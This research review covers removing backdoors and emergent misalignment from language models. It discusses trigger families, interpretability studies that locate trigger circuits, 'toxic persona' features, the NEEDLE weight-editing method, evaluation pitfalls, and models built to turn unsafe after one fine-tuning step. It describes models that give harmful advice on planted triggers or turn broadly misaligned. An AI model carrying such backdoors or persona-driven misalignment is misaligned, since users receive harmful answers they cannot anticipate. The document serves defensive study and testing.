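If we treat the last row as the error rate of the keyword detector that scored the answers, RapidUn removed about 87% of the behavior on the original triggers and about 88% on the held-out ones, so forgetting spread as far as the behavior had. Even with ten poisoned examples, the rates fell to 24% and 15%, respectively.

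This would be excellent news if the triggers were diffuse, but the examples Zhao and colleagues print are all short insertions such as "aloha", "hey" and ">>>". They divide the triggers into surface, style and semantic families, and describe the semantic ones as involving paraphrase or a change of context. The held-out triggers are new variants from the same families, and they caution that the test doesn't cover arbitrary paraphrases. They also report only totals, so strong results on the other two families could obscure a weak result on the semantic one. Their data preparation records each trigger's family, so the results could be broken down by family without new training.

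## Where does the network represent the condition, and can it be removed there?

Most removal methods so far train a model on examples, and the optimizer determines which weights change. If researchers could find where a network turns the trigger into the behavior, they could edit that part directly, and the edit might also work for triggers that nobody has listed.

A conditional behavior has at least three parts inside the network. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes has to detect that a question is about the sea, be able to give harmful advice, and link the two. Removing the detection would also make the model answer badly about tides. Removing the ability to give harmful advice would make it safe on every trigger, but might weaken related abilities, such as warning people about poisons. Removing only the link would do the least damage. So when a study locates a backdoor, how much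 that helps with removal depends on which part it found.

### Detectors that control nothing

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked inside the Gaperon models, in which three-word Latin triggers set off the planted French and German backdoors. They used activation patching, which tests a component by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. They gave the model an English text followed by a fake trigger, a Latin phrase of the same length that has no effect. They then replaced the output of one attention head with its average output under the real trigger and measured

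Δ = log p(first French token | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(first French token | fake trigger).

A large Δ means the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that handle ordinary French, they repeated the copying without any trigger, from runs on French text into runs on English text.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the ten most important attention heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary French. For German, the overlap was six out of ten. Chance would produce almost no overlap. The model combined information about the trigger within the first quarter of its layers. It seems to detect the trigger early and then use its existing mechanism for choosing a language.

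That makes the shared heads a poor target for removal. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the German heads, the model became worse at predicting German both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. Disabling the French heads had no clear effect in the two larger models, perhaps because those models had trained on so much French that it was almost a default. Lasnier and colleagues warn that simply disabling such heads could damage general abilities.

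In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined the same models in finer detail, using sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. They scored each feature on how well it separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests. They then removed the highest-scoring features from the activations on triggered prompts, and separately added them on untriggered ones, to see whether the output language changed.

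Many features that detected the trigger well had no influence on the behavior. One feature in the attention output of layer 15 identified the French trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features at that site had no effect. The useful features were in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Removing a few of these at layer 15 cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. In the last layer, the top feature mostly promoted common French words, and removing the selected features there didn't stop the French at all, apparently because earlier layers had already determined the output language.

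So the link is easiest to cut in the middle of the network, and searching for whatever responds most reliably to the trigger can lead to the wrong place. This matters more when the trigger is diffuse. In the fish-recipe model, a feature for the sea would detect the trigger very well, but it would also be active in every harmless conversation about sailing.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know them. Removing features at layer 26 still cut French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. But they needed triggered prompts to pick out the features, so a real auditor in that position wouldn't have known which ones to remove.

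In nearly half of the 8-billion-parameter model's layers that could be compared, some of the same features detected both triggers. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no such sharing. Researchers can look for shared features before removing anything, which they can't do with Cross Activation Shift Distance.

### When prompts look alike to the model

The Gaperon triggers are fixed strings. For triggers that spread beyond their trained wording, the most relevant evidence comes from inoculation prompting, where prompts that never appeared in training can bring back a suppressed behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similarity in wording only partly predicts which prompts do this. A prompt is more likely to bring back the behavior if it produces an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produced.

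This would help explain why "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could revive the behavior it forbids. The sentence probably activates many of the same features as a request for that behavior. A LessWrong post, *inoculation prompting hides misalignment rather than…*, describes a model trained with the sentence "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." Four sentences absent from its training brought out misaligned answers just as strongly, although none did so in the untrained model.

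If internal similarity determines which prompts belong to the trigger region, a defender could use it to choose removal examples. They could record the model's activations on the known triggers, rank a large pool of ordinary prompts by similarity to them, and test the closest first. This might turn up questions about lighthouses, or about something nobody would have associated with fishing. But similarity only predicts the behavior here. The prompts could resemble each other in many ways that have no effect on the behavior, just as a perfect detector can have no effect on the output language.

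### The behavior as a persona

The behavior may be simpler than the conditions that set it off. Wang and colleagues looked for the source of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. Their sparse autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, added each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. Subtracting these ten from the misaligned models' activations reduced the misalignment.

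The strongest of the ten features activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others activate on sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model learned to imitate such characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened this imitation because it makes bad advice more probable. The toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined, whether the harmful data concerned health, law or car maintenance.

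That is encouraging for removal, because an edit to a shared feature wouldn't need a list of topics. But the feature doesn't cover everything people call misalignment. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors.

Wang and colleagues also found that the general behavior can go away while the narrow one stays. They took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or good health advice. After 35 small steps, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with the secure code and 0.5% with the health advice. But by the end of training, the model given only health advice was more likely than the other to write insecure code. The health data had apparently suppressed the persona without correcting the behavior the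 model had originally learned.

Later work partly supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features of the same kind in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then using them to produce misalignment.

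*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, and it attributes much of the apparently instant recovery after benign training to differences in response length. With the lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Differences in length are a harder explanation to apply to the steering experiments, which change the behavior without further training. Those experiments show that a direction can control misalignment, but fine-tuning could still leave a less consistent trace.

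### Why the general solution comes first

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarizes one explanation for the spread of misalignment, from Soligo and colleagues (2026). A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by becoming harmful in general or only about medicine. The general solution has a lower loss and is more stable, so ordinary training tends to find it.

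The same preference might help with removal. If one general tendency produces the harmful answers, the easiest way to fit a few good answers may be to weaken that tendency everywhere. That would explain why training on good health advice helps a model that became misaligned from training on insecure code.

A model may learn a conditional behavior, which is a narrower solution, only because other training data rule out the general one. For example, the fish-recipe model had to write safe recipes for everything except fish. If narrow solutions are less stable, further training should remove them fairly easily. But Dubiński and colleagues still found faint misalignment under coding prompts after 10,000 benign examples, which is a reason for doubt. An unstable solution could also turn into general misalignment instead of good behavior.

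### Does removing the persona work?

Drake and Eberstadt estimated a persona direction in 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models by comparing misaligned responses with aligned ones. When they added it to a model that shared only its original pretraining with the source model, the model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small but appeared across all eight test questions.

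When a model that bad medical advice had misaligned had its own persona direction removed from a band of layers while it answered, its misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction left them at about 22%. So the persona direction matters, but about half of the behavior doesn't depend on it, at least in those layers.

Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code had no effect on the medical model. After the activations were rescaled so that a few dominant dimensions wouldn't make all the directions look alike, the code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs of training topics were at 0.12 or below. Directions from two training runs on the same code data had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.84. The single persona that Wang and colleagues describe may therefore be several personas with a modest overlap.

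A third direction, built without any misaligned models, also caused misalignment when added, but removing it from the medical model did not reduce misaligned answers. The German backdoor showed the opposite pattern in a layer-by-layer test of the larger Gaperon model. Removing features could stop the German, but adding them to untriggered prompts produced German at most 1% of the time. Even if adding a direction produces the behavior, removing that direction may not stop it, so a defender should test the removal itself.

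Suppressing the persona during training can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activations away from the persona direction while they trained a model on bad medical advice. Once they stopped pushing, the model gave misaligned answers 28% of the time, compared with 19% after ordinary training. In a smaller model, the rate was 50%, compared with 24%. They suggest that the optimizer compensated by moving the model further toward the persona. Blocking the direction during training on insecure code did help, reducing misaligned answers from 5.1% to 2.0% of coherent prose responses.

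All of this concerns how a model acquires a behavior, but removal training could run into the same problem. If the defender suppresses the persona during training and the retention data include unnoticed harmful answers, the model still has to fit those answers and may compensate in the same way.

Not every harmful behavior depends on a persona. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on insecure code by updating all its weights, it learned to write insecure code but gave misaligned answers to general questions only 0.3% of the time. When they trained only a small set of added weights on the same data, the rate was 3.4%. Removing a persona from the first model would presumably not stop it from writing insecure code.

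### Refusal as a test case

Refusal is a well-known example of a behavior with a broad trigger and a simple internal cause. A chat model refuses requests for help with poisons, burglary and fraud, even though these requests have no wording in common. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that much of this behavior depends on a single activation direction. They identified the direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removing it suppressed refusal across many kinds of harmful request.

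If harmful advice about the sea worked in the same way, a defender could estimate its direction from fishing questions, and removing that direction would also stop the harmful advice about lighthouses. But in later work, Kim and colleagues estimated a main refusal direction and three more that capture how refusals vary, because they needed to protect refusal while removing backdoors. They removed all four directions at one middle layer in each of two small models, then tested each model on 128 harmful requests it had previously refused.

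| Removed from the activations | Gemma still refuses | Qwen still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 96% |
| Main direction | 48% | 70% |
| The three other directions | 27% | 59% |
| All four | 18% | 44% |
| Random directions, matched to all four | 56–81% | 73–81% |

The three additional directions affected refusal more than the main one. Intervening on random directions also reduced refusal considerably, so part of every drop comes from disturbing the model at all. The researchers intervened at only one layer, so later layers may have restored some of the refusals. The table is therefore compatible with one direction having a large effect when removed throughout the network, but not with refusal depending on that direction alone.

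Kim and colleagues also cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) and Siu and colleagues (2026) for the view that several directions influence refusal. Siu and colleagues steer models with refusal vectors that are each specific to one concept. If someone can change refusal for one subject at a time, the network doesn't represent the region uniformly, and an edit based on one subject might miss another.

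A simple mechanism for refusing also doesn't guarantee that the model detects every request it should refuse. The models that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested could refuse harmful requests, but often failed to when the request was in the past tense. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, makes a related distinction between how a model represents harmfulness and how it represents refusal. This separation helps someone removing a bad behavior, because they can act on the behavior, or on the link between detection and behavior, without knowing everything that the model detects.

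### Editing a backdoor out of the weights

The method that Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, called NEEDLE, edits the weights directly and needs no fine-tuning. It has four steps.

1. Take 100 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compute the difference in average activations at each layer while the model responds. Then remove any part of the difference that lies along the ordinary average, and scale the result to length 1. This is the backdoor direction b.
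2. Estimate the four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests, and make them the columns of a matrix R.
3. In each layer from 12 to 34, change the matrices W that write the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks into the residual stream, using the formula below.
4. Work upward one layer at a time. After each layer, add a small correction to the MLP matrix to restore any refusal activity that the earlier edits have disturbed.

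The formula is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

The vector u is the part of the backdoor direction b that is orthogonal to the refusal directions R. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the new matrix satisfies bᵀW′ = 0, so its output has no component along the backdoor direction. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because Rᵀu = 0.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what the protection does. Let refusal be the first axis and b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a block writes the vector (2, 1). Its component along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting that component leaves (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor but also cuts refusal from 2 to 0.8. With the formula, u = (0, 0.8) and the output becomes (2, −1.5), which also has zero component along b but keeps refusal at 2.

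The protection requires a larger edit, of length 2.5 instead of 2. In general, the length grows by a factor of 1/‖u‖. If the backdoor direction lay entirely within the refusal directions, u would be zero and no edit could satisfy both conditions.

The overlap was substantial. For a backdoor that made the models answer "You are stupid!", the average cosine similarity between b and the main refusal direction was 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen. With all four refusal directions included, it rose to 0.40 and 0.59. In one Gemma model, removing the backdoor without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. Protecting only the main direction still raised it by about 12 points, and the full method raised it by about 6.

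#### A baseline that trained on the wrong prompts

Kim and colleagues tested three behaviors, each with two versions of the trigger: the insult, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a secret key into code. NEEDLE reduced the average success rate from about 99% to 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. Overwriting, the method that Li and colleagues used on known phrases, reduced it to about 29% in both models.

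That gap comes entirely from the code backdoor. Overwriting cut the other two behaviors to 1% or less in every case, usually beating NEEDLE, whose worst result was 15.5%. But the code backdoor still worked 84% to 92% of the time after overwriting.

The choice of training prompts is probably the reason. The model inserted the key only if a prompt contained the trigger and also asked for code, but the overwriting run used the same kind of prompts, 100 general instructions, for every backdoor. The model presumably already responded normally to most of them, so there was little to correct. NEEDLE, by contrast, estimated its direction for the code backdoor from coding prompts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better, but it is a clear example of removal training that includes the trigger phrase, misses the coding requests that the backdoor also requires, and leaves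 the behavior almost unchanged.

### From a string to a region

NEEDLE finds its direction by comparing the same prompt with and without the trigger. No such pairs exist for the sea model. Subtracting average activations on ordinary questions from those on questions about the sea would mostly yield a direction for the sea itself, and removing it could damage the model's ability to answer questions about tides and ships.

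A better comparison would keep the questions fixed and vary the answers. The model only occasionally gave misaligned answers to the maritime question, so sampling it repeatedly would produce both harmful and harmless answers to the same question. Subtracting the average activations for one set of answers from those for the other should cancel most of what the sets share, including the maritime topic. Drake and Eberstadt built their persona direction from answers in a similar way. If a behavior occurred every time, the harmless answers would have to come from another source, and the direction might then also reflect differences in style.

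The defender could also put knowledge about the sea into R, so that the edit preserves it along with refusal. And if fishing, shipping and seafood turned out to use different directions, the formula extends to several at once. With the directions as the columns of a matrix B, and U = (I − RRᵀ)B,

W′ = W − U(UᵀU)⁻¹BᵀW.

This sets the output along every direction in B to zero and again leaves the output along R unchanged, provided that no combination of the directions in B lies entirely within R. Kim and colleagues did not try this. Each added direction also removes a little more of the space the model uses to represent everything else.

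#### How similar the directions have to be

How far such an edit spreads to held-out triggers depends on how closely the activation shifts they cause align with the direction the defender removes. Suppose a held-out trigger moves the activations along a unit vector h, raising the behavior's logit from −4 to +4. If c is the cosine similarity between h and the removed direction b, removing b leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the movement along h.

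| Similarity of the directions (c) | Movement that remains | Behavior on the held-out trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 75% |
| 0.27 | 93% | 97% |

The last row uses the similarity Drake and Eberstadt found between their code and medical directions. It matches their finding that removing one had no effect on the other, although they measured the similarity in rescaled activations. Even if two directions were fairly similar, at 0.6 for example, removing one would leave most of the other's behavior in place.

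The table assumes that later layers respond to everything along h. If they respond only to the part that h shares with b, removing b is enough, whatever the cosine between h and b. The dummy backdoors of Iwahana and colleagues give some reason to hope for this. Removing the dummy nearly disabled triggers of other types, even though their directions had a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8 to the dummy's. However, they removed the dummy by fine-tuning, which can change more than one direction.

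Fine-tuning may stop most triggers in a region but leave the strongest ones working. Projection has an advantage here because setting bᵀW to zero removes a layer's entire output along b, however large. If every part of the region acts through b, the strongest triggers should fail along with the weakest.

An edit inside the network should therefore cover a diffuse region if all parts of the region trigger the behavior through the same few directions, and if the defender estimates those directions from the affected model itself. Nobody seems to have checked this for a model whose trigger is a topic. A simple test would be to compute the direction separately from answers about fish and answers about shipping, and compare the two before editing anything. The defender would also need to check that the direction belongs to the unwanted behavior and not to something the model should keep, as with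 the direction that Abad and colleagues found in image classifiers.

More thorough edits also do more damage. When Kim and colleagues extended NEEDLE from layers 12–34 to all layers of a Gemma model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 3% to zero, but the loss in general ability rose from 0.2% to about 4%. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misaligned answers to 3.1% by removing the persona direction at every layer, but the model then gave more incoherent answers. The persona features may also have legitimate uses. Vetter and colleagues traced the features they studied to web documents about villains and domination, and a model without them might be worse at writing a convincing villain or recognizing a manipulative message.

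## How can one tell whether the behavior is gone from the whole region?

A low attack success rate on the known triggers can hide two failures. The behavior may survive on untested triggers, and the model may have replaced it on the tested ones with something nearly as bad. The second failure can occur even when the trigger is a single fixed phrase.

In 2026, a researcher re-examined two methods for removing a backdoor from Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. The phrase "Current year: 2024" triggered the backdoor, which made the models refuse any request, always in the same words. One method switched off the attention heads most involved in the backdoor. The other combined those heads' activations into a vector and subtracted it from a single layer.

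The usual measure counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact refusal wording, so a model that began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" counted as repaired. The researcher instead sorted answers into four categories: good, strange (a proper answer with an irrelevant addition or a typo), wrong (false, off the question or ignoring an instruction) and refused. Switching off 32 heads lowered the attack success rate on the Llama model to 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests.

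Subtracting the vector worked better, though much less well than the usual measure suggested. The researcher scored it with a behavioral attack success rate,

1 − (share of good answers to triggered prompts) / (share expected without the trigger).

| | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the usual attack success rate | 95% | 75% |
| Good answers to triggered prompts after removal | 30% | 21% |
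| Good answers expected without the trigger | 66% | 74% |
| Reduction in the behavioral rate | 46% | 28% |

The choice of measure also affected which repair looked best. By the usual rate, layer 20 was the best place to subtract the vector in the Llama model, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

The behavioral rate includes both leftover backdoor behavior and damage from the repair. A refusal of a harmless request is probably leftover behavior, while a wrong answer may be damage, so reporting the four categories separately helps distinguish the two.

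Damage can also appear on prompts without the trigger. When Kim and colleagues used overwriting on backdoors that caused refusals, the attack success rate fell to 0.5%, but the models' rate of harmful responses rose by 12 to 19 percentage points. Perhaps training the models to answer requests they had been refusing made them less likely to refuse in general. Similarly, a model that used to give harmful advice about the sea could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing to discuss boats.

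As with the slanted opinions that Das and colleagues planted, the right target rate for the behavior isn't always zero. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a model with a backdoor for complying with harmful requests complied 89% of the time with the trigger and 18% without it. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's own tendency to comply. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) cites attacks on text classifiers that score around 20% even with no poisoned training data, which would look like a backdoor without a comparison model.

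### Holding out whole kinds of cue

Suppose someone collects 200 questions about fishing and harbors, trains on a random half and tests on the rest. Almost every test question will have a close match in the training set, as most of Sanchez's held-out censored facts did. It is better to divide the region by kind of cue before training, and to test on kinds that were left out of training entirely.

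*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports such a test on a behavior that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt contains a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". The trigger is broad because the cue can also be an earlier answer inserted into the prompt, a distracting fact or a set of mislabeled examples.

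Researchers trained models to respond the same way with and without one kind of cue, a suggested answer, then tested them on new questions with that kind of cue and five others. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in how often a wrong cue made Llama 3.1 8B choose the wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without a cue.

| What the training made consistent | Trained kind of cue | Held-out kinds (average) |
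|---|---|---|
| Output text | 20 | 0 |
| Internal activations | 32 | 10 |
| Attention patterns | 28 | 7 |
| Rate of choosing the suggested answer | 51 | 23 |

A test with new questions but the same kind of cue would not have shown the difference between the columns. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether "held-out" means new questions or new kinds of cue.

The position of the cue also mattered. Every training cue came before the question, and new wordings placed there affected the trained models about as little as familiar ones. But when the cue came after the answer options, the activation-based method removed only 17% of its effect in Llama, compared with 82% when the cue came before them. Someone who held out only wordings would have concluded that the removal transferred almost completely, so it is worth holding out formats and positions as well as subjects.

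For the model that gives harmful advice about the sea, a sound test would have five steps.

1. Before training, sort the known triggers into kinds, such as seafood, maritime jobs, boating and naval history. Check that each kind sets off the behavior in the unrepaired model, because otherwise its absence later means nothing.
2. Train on some kinds and test on the others. Repeat with different kinds held out if the data allow it.
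3. Pair each test prompt with a similar one that lacks the cue, as Dubiński and colleagues did with their maritime and plain questions.
4. Train a second copy of the model on the same data without the triggered examples.
5. Put the same prompts to a model that never had the behavior.

The second copy shows how much of the improvement came from further training of any kind. Such a control barely weakened the backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, but Gupta and colleagues got mixed results. They trained their control on the same target answers but removed the cue from the prompts. In Gemma, this training produced about two thirds of the output-text method's improvement on the trained kind of cue. In Llama, it made the models follow cues more. Evidently, the result of one such control can't be assumed to hold for another.

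The cue may affect even a model that never had the behavior, so one subtracts its effect in that model from its effect in the repaired one, as in the measure Riché and colleagues used for inoculation prompts. One should also check what the repaired model still does well. The cue-trained models lost about as much of their response to correct cues as to wrong ones, so they had learned to give cues less weight but not to tell correct cues from wrong ones. Similarly, one should check that a repaired sea model still answers questions about tides.

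A held-out kind of prompt can be used for only one test. If the model gives harmful advice about naval history in that test and the developer adds naval history to the training set, the next test needs a new held-out kind.

### How many answers are enough?

If each answer shows the behavior with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n answers shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is below 5% when p is above about 1%. So if none of 300 answers shows the behavior, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% bound for n answers is 3/n.

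Rare behaviors need larger tests. Consider the 0.41% rate of misaligned answers that remained under a coding prompt after benign training. The number of answers needed to see at least one with 95% probability is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0041) ≈ 730.

A test with 300 answers would miss the behavior altogether 29% of the time.

When the trigger covers a broad region of meaning, the number of different prompts matters as well as the number of answers. If the behavior survives in 2% of the region and appears every time there, 100 random prompts from the region have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing it. Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't lower that chance, because the behavior is missed only when none of the prompts comes from the affected 2%.

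Suppose the behavior appears in only a tenth of the answers in that 2%. A tester who collects 1,500 answers would miss the behavior 5% of the time by using 1,500 prompts once each, but 20% of the time by using 100 prompts 15 times each. The 0.41% figure similarly comes from only eight questions, so it may not hold for others asked under the same prompt.

#### What the bound covers

These bounds hold only for the distribution from which the tester drew the prompts, and nobody can draw at random from every possible question about the sea. A tester might have another language model write the prompts, and that model might write mostly about fishing, sailing and sharks. If it never writes about lighthouses, the repaired model could give harmful advice about lighthouses every time and still produce no failures in 300 answers.

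Even when the test includes a kind of prompt, it can understate how often users see failures if that kind is more common among users' prompts than in the test. Let q be the kind's share of test prompts and w its share of users' prompts. The failure rate that users see can exceed the test's failure rate by a factor of up to the largest value of w/q across kinds. Suppose naval history makes up 1% of the test prompts but 20% of the questions at a maritime museum. If the model fails on every naval history prompt and no others, its failure rate is 1% in the test, but it gives harmful advice in 20% of the museum's conversations.

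Testing each kind separately avoids this problem for the kinds on the list. A 1% bound with 95% confidence takes about 300 answers for one kind. With ten kinds, it takes about 530 answers per kind to have 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold.

Kinds that nobody listed are harder to cover. Suppose the removal succeeds on all ten held-out kinds, and that those ten are a random sample of all the kinds in the region, which is a generous assumption. By the same formula with n = 10, the removal could still fail on up to 26% of kinds. Testing thousands more answers about the same ten kinds wouldn't lower that figure.

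### A clean baseline that contained the trigger

Matched prompts are useful only if the supposedly clean ones really lack the cue. In 2026, a researcher discovered a case where they contained it. The researcher had fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the 10,000 benign chat examples that Dubiński and colleagues had released, intending to use the model as an aligned control for another experiment. But in early tests, the model gave misaligned answers 4.65% of the time with no special system prompt. Three system prompts about medicine lowered the rate to between 0.7% and 1.3%, although the researcher had expected them to raise it.

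The cause was Qwen's chat template, which inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." when nobody supplies a system prompt. Every training example had therefore included this text, and so had the test condition that the researcher had taken for a clean baseline. The researcher then used 26 questions to compare the full default prompt with its second sentence alone.

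| Model | With the Qwen identity sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Second training run | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Third training run | 5.36% | 1.68% |
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |

The effect had the same direction in all three runs, but it was small and uneven. In the first run, three questions accounted for almost half of the gap. There was almost no gap on the eight standard questions on emergent misalignment; the researcher had written the other 18 questions. The identity sentence also made more answers incoherent, and the rates exclude those answers. Counting every answer reduces the first run's gap from 2.9 to 1.7 percentage points.

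It's also unclear why benign data caused any misalignment. The researcher suggests that some older turns in the conversations were mildly harmful, or that the fine-tuning undid some of Qwen's safety training. The researcher didn't test whether any other constant sentence would have become a trigger in the same way.

A removal could become conditional in the same way. If every removal example includes the default system prompt, the model may learn to give good advice about the sea only under that prompt. A business that writes its own system prompt could then see the harmful advice return. A tester should therefore check the exact text the model receives, including anything the template adds, and vary whatever stayed constant during training.

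#### Shared prompts and inoculation

Constant prompts also make the evidence on inoculation prompting harder to interpret. If the unwanted behavior is rarer once the inoculation prompt is removed, this may be because the prompt accounted for the bad examples, as intended. But it may also be because everything the model learned in that training depends on the prompt being present.

Another group of researchers tried to separate these explanations in seven experimental setups. They replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant text, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In five of the setups, at least one irrelevant prompt noticeably suppressed something the model had learned. When the researchers instead reworded the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that no single sentence was constant, the wanted behavior often came back, but the unwanted behavior often did too.

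This is good evidence that the confound exists, but the researchers couldn't determine how much of inoculation's benefit it explains. One setup was inconclusive, and in another the irrelevant prompts made the learned behavior spread more widely. Each result came from a single training run. They also point out that some inoculation prompts are requests for exactly what the training examples contain. The model then has little to learn, so the prompt may suppress learning in general.

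A removal experiment could, with little extra work, include an irrelevant constant sentence as a control. If adding that sentence reduces the behavior as much as a carefully written prompt does, the prompt's wording probably isn't responsible for the reduction.

### After the next update

A model can pass every one of these tests and still misbehave after further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test based only on inputs and outputs can rule this out, even with unlimited questions. If a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂, replacing these with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every output the same because A⁻¹A cancels. However, the next training step then changes the network differently. In a large enough network, one can choose A so that a single training step on harmless data makes the network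 produce a chosen forbidden output.

Bakman and colleagues also trained a Llama 3.2 3B model to have this weakness. It responded safely to 95% of harmful requests in one test, but to only 9% after a single training step on 32 ordinary instructions. The original model stayed at about 97%. When the training step used mathematics problems instead, the weakened model still responded safely 92% of the time. They built this weakness deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces it.

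A developer who expects to update a repaired model should test it again afterward, and should give the same update to a model that never had the removal training, for comparison. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their cue-trained models on benign instructions, all of them began to follow cues more often, but so did the original models. After the researchers subtracted the original models' increase, the relapse in the Gemma models was no larger than the variation between training runs.
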